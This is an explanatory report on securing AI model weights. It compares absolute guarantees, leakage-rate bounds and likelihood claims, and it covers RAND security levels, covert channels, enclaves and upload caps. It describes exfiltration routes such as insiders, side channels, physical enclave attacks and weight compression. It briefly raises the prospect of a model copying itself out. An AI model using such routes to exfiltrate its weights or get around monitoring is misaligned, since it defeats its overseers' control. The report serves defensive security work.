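# Whether the security of AI model weights can be guaranteed or only bounded to a stated leakage rate

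## What does it mean to guarantee, or to bound, the security of model weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Together they represent the model's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers, so customers never receive the weights. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model themselves.

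Security engineers call the unauthorised removal of weights exfiltration. When they describe a model as secure against it, they may be making any of three claims. An absolute guarantee means that no information about the weights can leave by any path the claim covers. A leakage bound means that information can leave no faster than a stated rate, given stated assumptions. A likelihood claim is a judgement, without a rate or a proof, that a named class of attacker would probably fail. The differences matter a good deal to outsiders who have to rely on the claim, such as a government that has agreed to let a rival keep a powerful model in a particular building.

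### A file that nobody can call back

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the size of frontier models, the most capable of their day, in the terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). That figure is based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. A model's size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Seventy billion weights at one byte each fill 70 gigabytes, which fits on a flash drive, while a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes.

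A thief avoids nearly all of the cost of making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, costs less than half a cent. A developer can watch how customers use a closed model and ban those who misuse it, but it can't supervise a thief, who can also alter the weights to remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on a model with public weights are "effectively meaningless", and the same is true of a stolen model.

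The loss is also permanent. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot disable stolen copies of the weights or even count them. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Who might take it

RAND lists 38 ways outside attackers could get at the weights, most of which have precedents in real attacks on other systems. The methods include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. Defending against one of these does not protect against the others. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes a technician or finds a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

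Almost all of the experts RAND consulted worried about insiders, including experts who agreed on little else. Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain, and so do contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given to a third party. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the episode shows that insider access can extend to people outside the company.

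*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about securing a data centre under an international agreement on what AI chips may be used for. One party, the prover, owns the data centre, and the other, the verifier, installs monitors and sends inspectors. The prover is a covert adversary, meaning a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. It can hide equipment inside servers or walls before any inspector arrives, which no ordinary hacker can do. But it also has far more to lose, because it fails the first time an inspector catches it, while a hacker needs to succeed only once.

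Finally, a model acting on its own might try to copy itself out. For this reason, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data centres, urged developers in her talk *Security* to treat AI systems as a new type of insider. She did not think any specification could indefinitely contain an AI far beyond human ability, but she thought strong containment would allow time to find something better.

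### The absolute guarantee

An absolute guarantee would be, for example, that nothing can enter or leave a data centre except through optical cables that a verifier monitors. MIRI describes this as the ideal but does not require it. Heat and slow magnetic fields also carry very small amounts of information, so a designer who promises zero leakage has to block them as well as the faster channels. According to the study, that would be far more expensive than keeping total leakage to a low rate.

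A guarantee of zero leakage is false if it overlooks even one path, however slow. For some software, engineers can support a guarantee with a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code obeys a stated rule. But such a proof covers only the software, so it doesn't rule out a technician copying the weights onto a flash drive.

### The likelihood claim, and RAND's five levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses likelihood claims, and most of those use RAND's scale. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system at that level should withstand.

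| Level | Attackers in view | RAND's wording | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | "can likely thwart" | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | "can likely thwart most" | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies | "can likely thwart" | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
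| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | "can likely thwart most" | Hardware limits on output rate, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND's wording for its security levels gets weaker as the attackers get stronger. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks it faces, while for an SL5 system one "could plausibly" claim this, which leaves open whether the claim would be true. RAND added in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Others have since started to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, called an SL5 Standard.

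These judgements rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and on a review of published cases. The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Published cases cannot settle the disagreement because, according to many of the government specialists RAND interviewed, the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

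Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has attached a probability to the top level, SL5. In an online forum discussion he called for "state proof" security, by which he meant an 80 to 90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. He thought SL5 roughly corresponded to that. By top priority he meant one of the three cyberattacks that a state ranked highest in a given year. He had in mind the attacker in RAND's highest category, with the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

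Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no security is fully state-proof, and arguably none is fully anything-proof. Greenblatt dropped the word "fully", but the critic still argued that RAND's measures would not deliver those odds for a file in use, and that the isolation alone would stop any company from adopting them. He also doubted that anybody could write a perfect security policy, even if enforcement were perfect.

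Neither side offered data, so the 80 to 90% is best read as a definition of what Greenblatt wanted, not a measurement of what SL5 provides. The figure is still useful because it shows that a likelihood needs a time period, which the word "likely" leaves out. If the risk stayed constant and each two-year period were independent of the last, an 80 to 90% chance of holding out for two years would fall to between 51 and 73% over six years, and a treaty might need to last longer than that.

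Current practice is well below the top level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. A 2026 Financial Times report, relayed in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report's placement came from two unnamed people, not from the companies, and Reuters could not verify it. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the industry at roughly SL3. These assessments may well share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

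The developers' own statements are vaguer. Anthropic has said that its in-house ASL-3 standard makes it highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, which is also a claim about likelihood. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states in future, and that Google DeepMind's plans went no further than SL4.

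In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. A model on a disconnected disk in a vault is much easier to guard than one that answers millions of customers, but it earns no revenue.

### The leakage bound, and how long a theft takes

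A leakage bound assumes that some information will get out. Information can travel through covert channels, which are paths that nobody built or approved to carry it. Many of these exploit side channels, the physical by-products of computing such as radio emission, sound or changes in power draw. MIRI gives the example of a data centre whose defences limit all such traffic to a few kilobits (thousands of bits) per second.

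A designer has to limit channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Someone whispering across a noisy room can get a message through by speaking slowly and repeating each word, but the noise limits how much can get through per minute, however the message is encoded. Capacity depends on how rapidly the signal can vary and how well it stands out from the noise, so a defender can lower it by weakening the signal or adding noise. Real devices fall short of the theoretical maximum, so they leak less than a bound on capacity allows.

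The design is appealing partly because physics limits every attacker, so nobody has to guess how skilled the attacker is. But the calculation still assumes that the list of channels is complete and that the shielding and noise generators stay as the verifier left them. It would be irrelevant if someone carried out a drive in their pocket. MIRI's case for the design comes from a three-week literature survey, which predicts that parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting it.

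Given a bound, the time a thief needs follows from one division:

time to steal = effective size ÷ leakage rate

Effective size is the fewest bits a thief needs to rebuild a model good enough for their purpose. In the simplest case, the thief wants the whole file. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each is 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, the transfer takes 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. MIRI gives the same example and says "over three years". Over an ordinary link of one gigabit per second, the same transfer would take under ten minutes. A two-terabyte model at 5 kilobits per second would take about a century.

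The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the leakage rate, and either can change in the thief's favor. A thief who accepts a compressed version a quarter of the size waits less than eleven months for the 70-billion-weight model. Ten undetected channels of 5 kilobits per second each, used in parallel, cut the time for the full version from three and a half years to a little over four months. The defender can lengthen the time with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave, as in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Whether three and a half years is long enough depends on how soon the model stops being worth stealing.

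The same division shows why a leakage bound suits weights and very little else. A later RAND report notes that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen, and Thiergart observed that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. At 5 kilobits per second, a thousand characters of code would leak in less than two seconds.

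## Can any system be proved to leak nothing?

A guarantee of zero leakage would protect a few lines of code just as well as a terabyte of weights, and nobody would have to estimate an attacker's skill or how long the weights will stay valuable.

The best argument for seeking such a guarantee is that a proof covers every input the system could receive, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. When testers fail to break a system, they learn only that the attacks they tried don't work. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that no attacker, not even a machine far more intelligent than people, can do what is mathematically impossible. A proof can be very hard to find, but a short program can check it mechanically. An AI that nobody trusts could therefore write the proof, and two governments that distrust each other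 could each check it with their own software.

A proof also doesn't weaken with time, whereas a likelihood such as Greenblatt's 80 to 90% shrinks with every further year. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine, and most of the trouble with absolute guarantees comes from differences between that description and the actual machine.

### What a proof of zero leakage has to show

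Before engineers can prove that a system leaks nothing, they need an exact definition of leaking nothing. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the standard one, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. Applied to secrets, this means that an outsider's view must stay the same when the secret changes:

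view(question, secret A) = view(question, secret B), for every question and every pair of secrets

Here "view" means everything the outsider can observe. Consider a program that holds a secret whole number and receives a question, also a number, from an outsider. It has two lines:

1. Count from 1 up to the secret.
2. Answer with the question plus one.

A proof of noninterference compares two runs with the same question and different secrets. Before line 1, everything the outsider can see is the same in both runs. Line 1 reads the secret but changes only a private counter, so this is still true afterwards. Line 2 uses only the question, so the answers are the same too. If the question is 5, the answer is 6, whatever the secret. The argument doesn't depend on what the secrets are, so it covers every secret at once, which testing could never do. Proofs about real software often follow the same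 pattern over thousands of lines, with a computer checking each step.

Yet anyone who times the program can learn its secret. On a machine that counts to a billion in one second, the answer comes at once if the secret is 10 and after a second if it is a billion. The proof is correct for a view that includes only the answer, not the time at which it arrives. Once the view includes time, the proof fails at line 1, and the programmer has to remove the counting or make every run last as long as it would for the largest possible secret. A complete view would also have to include physical side channels, which depend on the machine as well as the program.

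A model's answers are calculated from its weights, so changing the weights changes the answers. Strict noninterference is therefore impossible for a model that answers customers, though it is possible for one kept in a vault. The most anyone could prove about a working model is that nothing leaks except through its answers, which the developer has to deal with separately.

### Proofs about software

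The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls what all other programs on a computer may access. At roughly 10,000 lines of code, seL4 is small for a kernel. Murray and colleagues (2013) published a machine-checked proof that seL4, suitably configured, enforces a form of noninterference between the programs it separates. An engineer could put the weights in one compartment and the network connection in another, and the proof would rule out the kernel passing data between them unless the configuration allowed it.

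Their proof covers the code that programmers wrote, which is harder than proving something about a design. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that security properties tend to get lost when engineers develop an abstract design step by step into a working program. For example, if a design allows a program to reply with any number, a program that always replies with the secret number satisfies that design.

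But the seL4 proof covers only what programs can store and read, not how long operations take. Two compartments on one processor may share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program in one compartment can signal to a program in the other by either filling the cache, which slows the other program down, or leaving it alone. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as its makers specify. It covers only the kernel, while a data centre that serves a large model also relies on AI chips and the software that runs on them.

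Other researchers have brought timing into the proof by changing the processor. *BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a processor for customers who send confidential data to somebody else's server. The processor marks the data as "blinded" and puts the same mark on everything it computes from them. If blinded data would affect anything observable, including the program's running time or the memory addresses it uses, the processor stops the program with a fault. It would stop the two-line program at line 1, because the secret determines when the counting ends. Someone who times a permitted program learns no more than if it had run on a string of zeros of the same length. The different versions of the design reduce speed by 8 to 25%.

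The machine-checked proof of BliMe covers a simplified set of instructions, not the full processor that the team built. It also assumes that the hardware works as designed and that attackers can't reach it physically. If a company used BliMe to protect weights, the processor would fault when it combined the company's blinded weights with a customer's blinded question, because the rules forbid combining blinded data from two owners. If the customer left the question unblinded, the answer would be blinded like the weights, and only the company could decrypt it. The company would then have to decide which answers to release, and no proof about the processor could show that releasing them was safe.

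Most processors have no such protection, and they leak in ways their makers did not foresee. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether the program will need them, and discards the work if it guessed wrong. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that recover secrets from the traces this discarded work leaves. A 2017 security proof that assumed discarded work leaves no trace would have looked sound but given no protection against Spectre. In *Transient execution vulnerabilities in the security context of server hardware*, Randal (2023) found that eliminating the guesswork was still the only reliable defence against Spectre after years of research. Randal also reported that public cloud companies generally leave many of the available protections switched off because of their cost.

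### Enclaves, and who can touch the machine

An enclave runs a program in a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine, even the operating system, cannot read. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run an AI model this way. The model's owner stores the weights encrypted. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it with a built-in key, a procedure called attestation. A separate key service checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches a program the owner has approved. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its own memory, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models.

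Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues (2019) designed *MI6*, an experimental processor, to provide a precise guarantee they call strong isolation. An attacker whose software runs on the same machine as the enclave should be able to learn nothing that an attacker on a different machine couldn't. The remote attacker can only send requests, read the replies and time them. This definition suits an AI model in use because it doesn't cover leakage through the replies but forbids the rest. To meet it, MI6 divides the shared cache between programs and clears leftover traces from a processor core whenever an enclave starts or stops running there. Protected programs run about 16% slower on average. Bourgeat and colleagues assume bug-free hardware and an attacker without physical access.

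Commercial enclaves offer weaker assurance. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims to reduce a machine owner's access to the enclave until attacking it is no longer "economically or logically viable", as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Meeting that goal would make attacks less likely but wouldn't rule them out, since an attack that isn't worth the expense to a criminal may still be worth it to a state. Attestation confirms that the approved program is running, but the program may contain a bug, or an attacker may have corrupted the tools that built it.

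Chip makers generally exclude attackers who can handle the hardware from their security guarantees. In 2025 academic teams published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that together defeated enclave protections on Intel and AMD server processors. The TEE.fail team could also use extracted keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing on AI chips. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to protect against physical attacks. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts may find that acceptable. In an agreement between rival states, though, the attacker owns the building and can handle the hardware. RAND recommends enclaves for SL4 and SL5 on the condition that they include protection against physical attack.

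### One-way links

A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so its security doesn't rest on software. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one made from optical fibre. The sending device has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. Splitters, pieces of fused glass that copy a light signal, let the owner watch both sides of the isolator for any signal going the wrong way.

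A data diode is about as near to an absolute guarantee as engineers can get, because an inspector can confirm that the receiving end has nothing to transmit with. But the guarantee covers only the diode's own fibre, and a working model needs traffic both ways. If the diode points into the facility, questions can reach the model but no answers can come out through it. If it points outwards, hackers can't send commands in through it, but the weights could leave. Cankaya uses an inward diode for the narrower purpose of letting an inspector send requests into a sealed auditing system.

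*Side-channels*, an online essay, argues that it is easier to keep information out of a computation than to keep it in, because an attacker outside the computer has more tools than one inside. Someone outside who wants to know what the computer is calculating can use microphones, accurate clocks and magnetic sensors, or open the case. An AI confined to a pure calculation has only its inputs, and as long as the computer calculates correctly, the result cannot depend on anything else in the room. A developer who wanted an AI to know nothing of virology would therefore train it on data with no trace of the subject, and would give it no clock, network connection or source of randomness.

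Commenters objected that rounding errors in arithmetic reveal something about the processor, that Spectre lets a confined program read data from its surroundings, and that a program without a clock might improvise one by causing memory errors. The essay's author replied that attacks like Spectre need unpredictable timing, which a strictly deterministic system would not provide. One critic thought this circular, because removing every source of unpredictability is the hard part.

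The author gave a rate of 0.2 to 20 random memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, no more than 0.06 faults would be expected in the whole training run, and a random fault would carry no useful information. The argument is persuasive if developers can make thousands of AI chips behave deterministically. The author was confident that they could do so without noticeably slowing the chips, but did not demonstrate it. Securing weights is the harder of the two problems, because a thief on the outside can use any physically possible means to extract them.

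### Why hardware resists proof

All the proofs above assume that the hardware does what its designers intended, so some researchers want to extend the guarantee to the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed chips that would not run a program without a proof that it complied with agreed rules. Petrie and colleagues (2025) developed a related idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would check the chip's activity against rules that the parties could update, and would disable the chip if anyone broke into the enclosure. Both proposals would leave far less hardware to trust, but the parties would still have to establish that the secure processor matched its design.

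Hardware trojans, malicious changes made to a chip during manufacture, are one reason to doubt that any system can be proved to leak nothing. A chip's transistors depend on dopants, tiny amounts of impurity that control how silicon conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues (2013) showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing its dopants, without adding components or moving wires. In one example, they weakened a random number generator enough to make its keys guessable, and it still passed its built-in tests.

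Sugawara and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could make the regions altered by such trojans visible under an electron microscope, so Cankaya probably overstates the difficulty in calling the trojans nearly impossible to detect even with one. But they had to strip the chip down first, which destroys it, so an inspector can check only a sample. If one chip in 100 is sabotaged, an inspector who takes apart 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one sabotaged chip. If the saboteur needs only one chip in 10,000, the chance drops to 3%. The risk of detection can deter a saboteur, but sampling can't prove that the remaining chips are clean.

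Nuclear arms control has the longest experience with this problem. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead's radiation and displays only a pass or a fail. Both sides have to trust the electronics, since the inspectors could hide a transmitter in the device and the owner could rig it to show a pass. According to Cankaya, researchers have worked on such systems for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

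Cankaya's paper is a draft that invites correction. The review's finding means that the builders could not show a suspicious rival that their devices had no flaws, not that every device was flawed. That is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to give such a guarantee for an AI data centre. An information barrier only has to produce one bit per measurement, whereas an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, contains 80 billion transistors, and large models run on thousands of chips.

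Defenders of proof can reply that it works for very small components. A circuit that compares two bits has four possible inputs, and an engineer can test them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has far too many inputs to test, but a proof can cover them. Some arms-control researchers have gone back to the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with a few thousand transistors. An inspector can see the whole circuit under a microscope, and its makers are very unlikely to have planted a trojan to subvert a treaty that nobody had thought of yet.

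Cankaya accepts the reply for tasks such as comparing bits, managing memory slots and reading file headers. He thinks that only formally verified logic can withstand every software attack, and that only very minimal devices can have it. He therefore advises against trying to build general-purpose processors that rival states would both trust, and prefers to have each side's trusted devices check the other's. In such a design, a formally verified component can control what leaves the system while unverified chips run the model.

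Even a system that checks each result before releasing it can leak a little. In Cankaya's design, a result leaves the auditing system only if the two sides' devices agree on it. A malicious device can force a disagreement, and its maker learns one bit from the missing result. Since honest devices also fail from time to time, the parties can't treat every failure as an attack. Cankaya therefore proposes a budget, in which the parties agree on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate if it is exceeded. At one tolerated fault a day, up to 365 bits could leak in a year.

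### How computer security came to tolerate rates

Computer scientists had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program so that it could not pass on what it learned while running. If a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data, the program could write the data to a file for its owner to read later. It could also hide the data in the customer's bill, if the owner sees a copy, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program could detect. Lampson coined the term "covert channel" for paths like the last one. He doubted that there would ever be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

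Noninterference partly answered that doubt, because a proof can rule out all the channels in a mathematical model without listing them. But the channels in real systems remained hard to remove. A covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, so engineers can't simply fix it like a bug. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, illustrates this with a payroll system. A secret payroll program has to read an employee's hours from a non-secret record before a non-secret program resets them to zero. The simplest arrangement is for the payroll program to send a message when it has finished, but it can then signal secrets by choosing when to send the message.

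Engineers can close this channel with a filter that returns a blank reply immediately, whatever the payroll program does. But the reply then no longer shows the non-secret program when it is safe to reset the hours, so the system has to keep old copies of them. It can't keep the copies forever, and it can't detect when the payroll program has read them, so it may delete one too soon and pay the employee the wrong amount. The non-secret program also gets no warning if the original request is lost. Moskowitz and Kang concluded from conflicts like these that many practical high-security systems can never be entirely free of covert channels.

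The US government had already accepted this in its official standard. In 1985 the Department of Defense issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, which graded computers by how far users could trust them with classified information. Its highest class required a verified design. But its guideline on covert channels recognised that slowing a channel down often slows the computer for legitimate users too, and it offered developers these rates as a guide:

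| Rate of a covert channel | Guidance in the Orange Book |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | "High"; it does not seem appropriate to call the system secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel wherever possible |

The Department of Defense chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it thought a system could hardly count as secure if secrets could leak as fast as a terminal normally printed. It accepted 1 bit per second because slow channels were built so deeply into existing systems that removing them could be very expensive. It did not derive either figure from the harm a leak would do. Auditing was a compromise for channels that developers could not afford to close, since it at least let administrators notice a serious leak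 and respond.

A leak of 1 bit per second was not negligible for the documents that these computers held, because it amounts to about 10,800 characters a day, or several pages of text. Model weights are much larger. MIRI's example rate for a data centre, 5 kilobits per second, is fifty times the 100 bits per second that the Orange Book called high, yet leaking the 70-billion-weight model at that rate would still take three and a half years. It would take about 177 years at 100 bits per second and nearly 18,000 years at 1 bit per second.

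A low rate can nevertheless be misleading when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang described a channel that carries one bit each time someone uses it, without error, but takes twice as long with every use. The first bit takes one tick of a clock, the next takes two, then four, then eight. After n uses it has carried n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so its average rate is

n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

which falls towards zero as n grows. Channel capacity in this case is the rate approached in the long run, so the capacity of this channel is exactly zero. Yet it delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes, while 40 bits take nearly 35 years. Their other example was blunter: a channel that delivers 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and nothing but noise ever after. Its capacity is also zero, and it could give away a password at once.

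"Covert Channels—Here to Stay?" (1994) proposed that designers set a "small message criterion" alongside any limit on capacity, to account for the length of the message and how accurately it arrives. The paper accepted capacity as a measure for very long files sent over a long time, which would include a file of weights. But the key that decrypts the file may be only 256 bits long, and at the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, it would leak in a little over four minutes.

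## How does a cap on outgoing data turn theft into a matter of time?

A two-terabyte file of weights is more than 60 billion times as long as a 256-bit key, so a defender who firmly caps total outgoing data can let a lot out and still keep most of the file from leaking.

Ryan Greenblatt set out this argument in detail in a 2024 post for Redwood Research, though he thought the basic idea was already well known. A company with a closed model has to send out only the model's answers, which are short pieces of text, so it could cap the total amount of data that leaves the servers running the model. Most defences try to keep hackers off the servers, whereas this cap still works after hackers have taken over all of them, because the outgoing connection limits how fast they can send out the weights.

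### How much text a popular model sends out

The cap is useful only if the answers are small compared with the weights. Greenblatt's general reason for expecting this is how developers divide their spending. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most capable model for its training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text per weight. If customers then ran vastly more tokens than that through the developer's best model, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected a top model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens for customers as it did in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Most of these would be input tokens, which don't have to leave the building.

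Multiplying 20 tokens per weight by 100 gives 2,000, so by this reasoning the answers could be far larger than the weights or about the same size. Greenblatt called the ratio between the two sizes the main uncertainty in his proposal. He also thought the argument was weaker for cheaper models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers keep small to serve huge numbers of people.

His worked example was GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. He assumed that GPT-4's weights would fill one terabyte when compressed and that each new generation would have ten times as many weights, which gives 100 terabytes for GPT-6. He then imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

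8 billion people × 100,000 tokens = 800 trillion tokens

If each token took up 0.1 bits, all the books together would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt described as optimistic. Without compression, a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes up to 16.6 bits, which would make the books more than 16 times as large as the weights. At one bit per token, they would be the same size. Greenblatt also ignored improvements in efficiency, which could make the real GPT-6 much smaller and a cap less useful as a result.

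### Compressing the answers

To get near 0.1 bits, Greenblatt proposed two data centres. The inner one holds the strong model, and the outer one deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company could afford to lose. The strong model writes an answer, and the weaker model then goes through it, predicting each token from the ones before. A method called arithmetic coding uses few bits for the tokens that the weaker model predicted well and many for the surprises:

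bits for a token = −log₂(probability the weaker model gave it)

A token to which the weaker model gives a probability of 50% takes one bit to send, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. To average 0.1 bits per token, the weaker model would typically have to give the right token a probability of about 93%. The outer data centre runs the same weaker model and gets the same predictions, so it recovers the answer exactly.

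Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt's post by training a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's answers then compressed to less than one bit per token, and the compression improved when both models were bigger. Greenblatt still thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weaker one can easily predict.

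In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small open model, Mistral-7B, to compress real conversations between people and chatbots to 0.18 of their original size. Extra training on the topic of the conversation lowered the ratio to 0.09, or roughly 1.4 bits per token. That is about 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure, but his figure assumes a small model trained to imitate one particular strong model, and theirs was not.

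Customers rarely need an answer's exact wording, so the team also tried shortening the answers. On 90 competition mathematics problems, ordinary solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus compressed to 0.073 of their original size. When the team asked Opus to restate each solution as succinctly as possible, the restatements compressed to 0.039 of the original solutions' size. The restatements were about four times shorter before compression, but they lacked the predictable filler that compresses best, so the compressed size only fell by about half.

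A second calculation by Greenblatt can be used to estimate what these ratios mean for a thief. He started from OpenAI's public claim that it generated about 100 billion words a day, and estimated 200 trillion tokens in six months for GPT-6. Suppose the company sets the cap at exactly what those answers need, and a thief somehow takes over all of it.

| How the answers leave | Bits per original token | Cap for six months | Time to send 100 terabytes of weights |
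|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16.6 | 415 terabytes | About six weeks |
| Exact compression, as measured by Rinberg and colleagues | 1.4 | 35 terabytes | About 17 months |
| Succinct restatement, as measured by Rinberg and colleagues | 0.6 | 15 terabytes | Just over three years |
| Greenblatt's optimistic figure | 0.1 | 2.5 terabytes | 20 years |

A real thief could not use the whole cap for long, because customers would stop getting answers. To stay unnoticed, the thief would have to hide the weights in genuine answers, and checking those answers for hidden data would lower the rate further. But the thief may be able to compress the weights more than Greenblatt assumed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports 16- to 100-fold compression with little loss.

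Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more drastic method, based on the game of Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its solution. On one set of competition mathematics problems, those ten bits replace a full answer from Opus of about 18,000 bits, a ratio of 0.0006. A company could keep Opus behind a very tight cap and put Haiku outside it to write the full answers.

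The ten bits do not carry much of Opus's ability, however, so customers who pay for the stronger model would often get the weaker one's work. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the method solved 23 to 72% on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. When Haiku answered its own questions, without help from Opus, it still solved 19 to 67% on the easier tests and 7 to 36% on the harder ones, so most of the benefit came from making Haiku think again. The test also favored the method, because Opus could see the correct answer when it replied.

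Even exact compression can fail in practice, because the two copies of the weaker model must compute identical probabilities, and AI chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation because of rounding. One small mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. The team limits the damage to one block by restarting the code at intervals, but regards reliable decoding across different machines as an open problem.

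### Counting every way out

To keep data from leaving by routes other than the cables, Greenblatt would put the servers in a building with a single entrance, thick concrete walls and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. After training began, nothing would leave except people, and guards would search and scan them on the way out. Technicians would work in groups of five and watch one another. He accepted that a determined attacker might still drill through a wall or smuggle out a metal-free storage device, but he thought forcing attackers to try such things would be a big win.

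Enforcing the cap is simple because the device only has to count outgoing data. Greenblatt proposed optical splitters that copy the outgoing signal to several independent monitors, some made by unusual manufacturing processes in case ordinary chips contain a hidden flaw. The monitors would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. He also proposed a cable physically unable to carry data above a certain rate, so that stealing the weights would take a long time even if every monitor failed.

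All this equipment needs to be separate from the servers because a hacker who controls a server can change any limit written in its software, but cannot reconfigure a counter that accepts no commands from it. Cankaya thought engineers could formally verify very minimal devices, and a counter is closer to that than a device that has to determine whether a message is legitimate.

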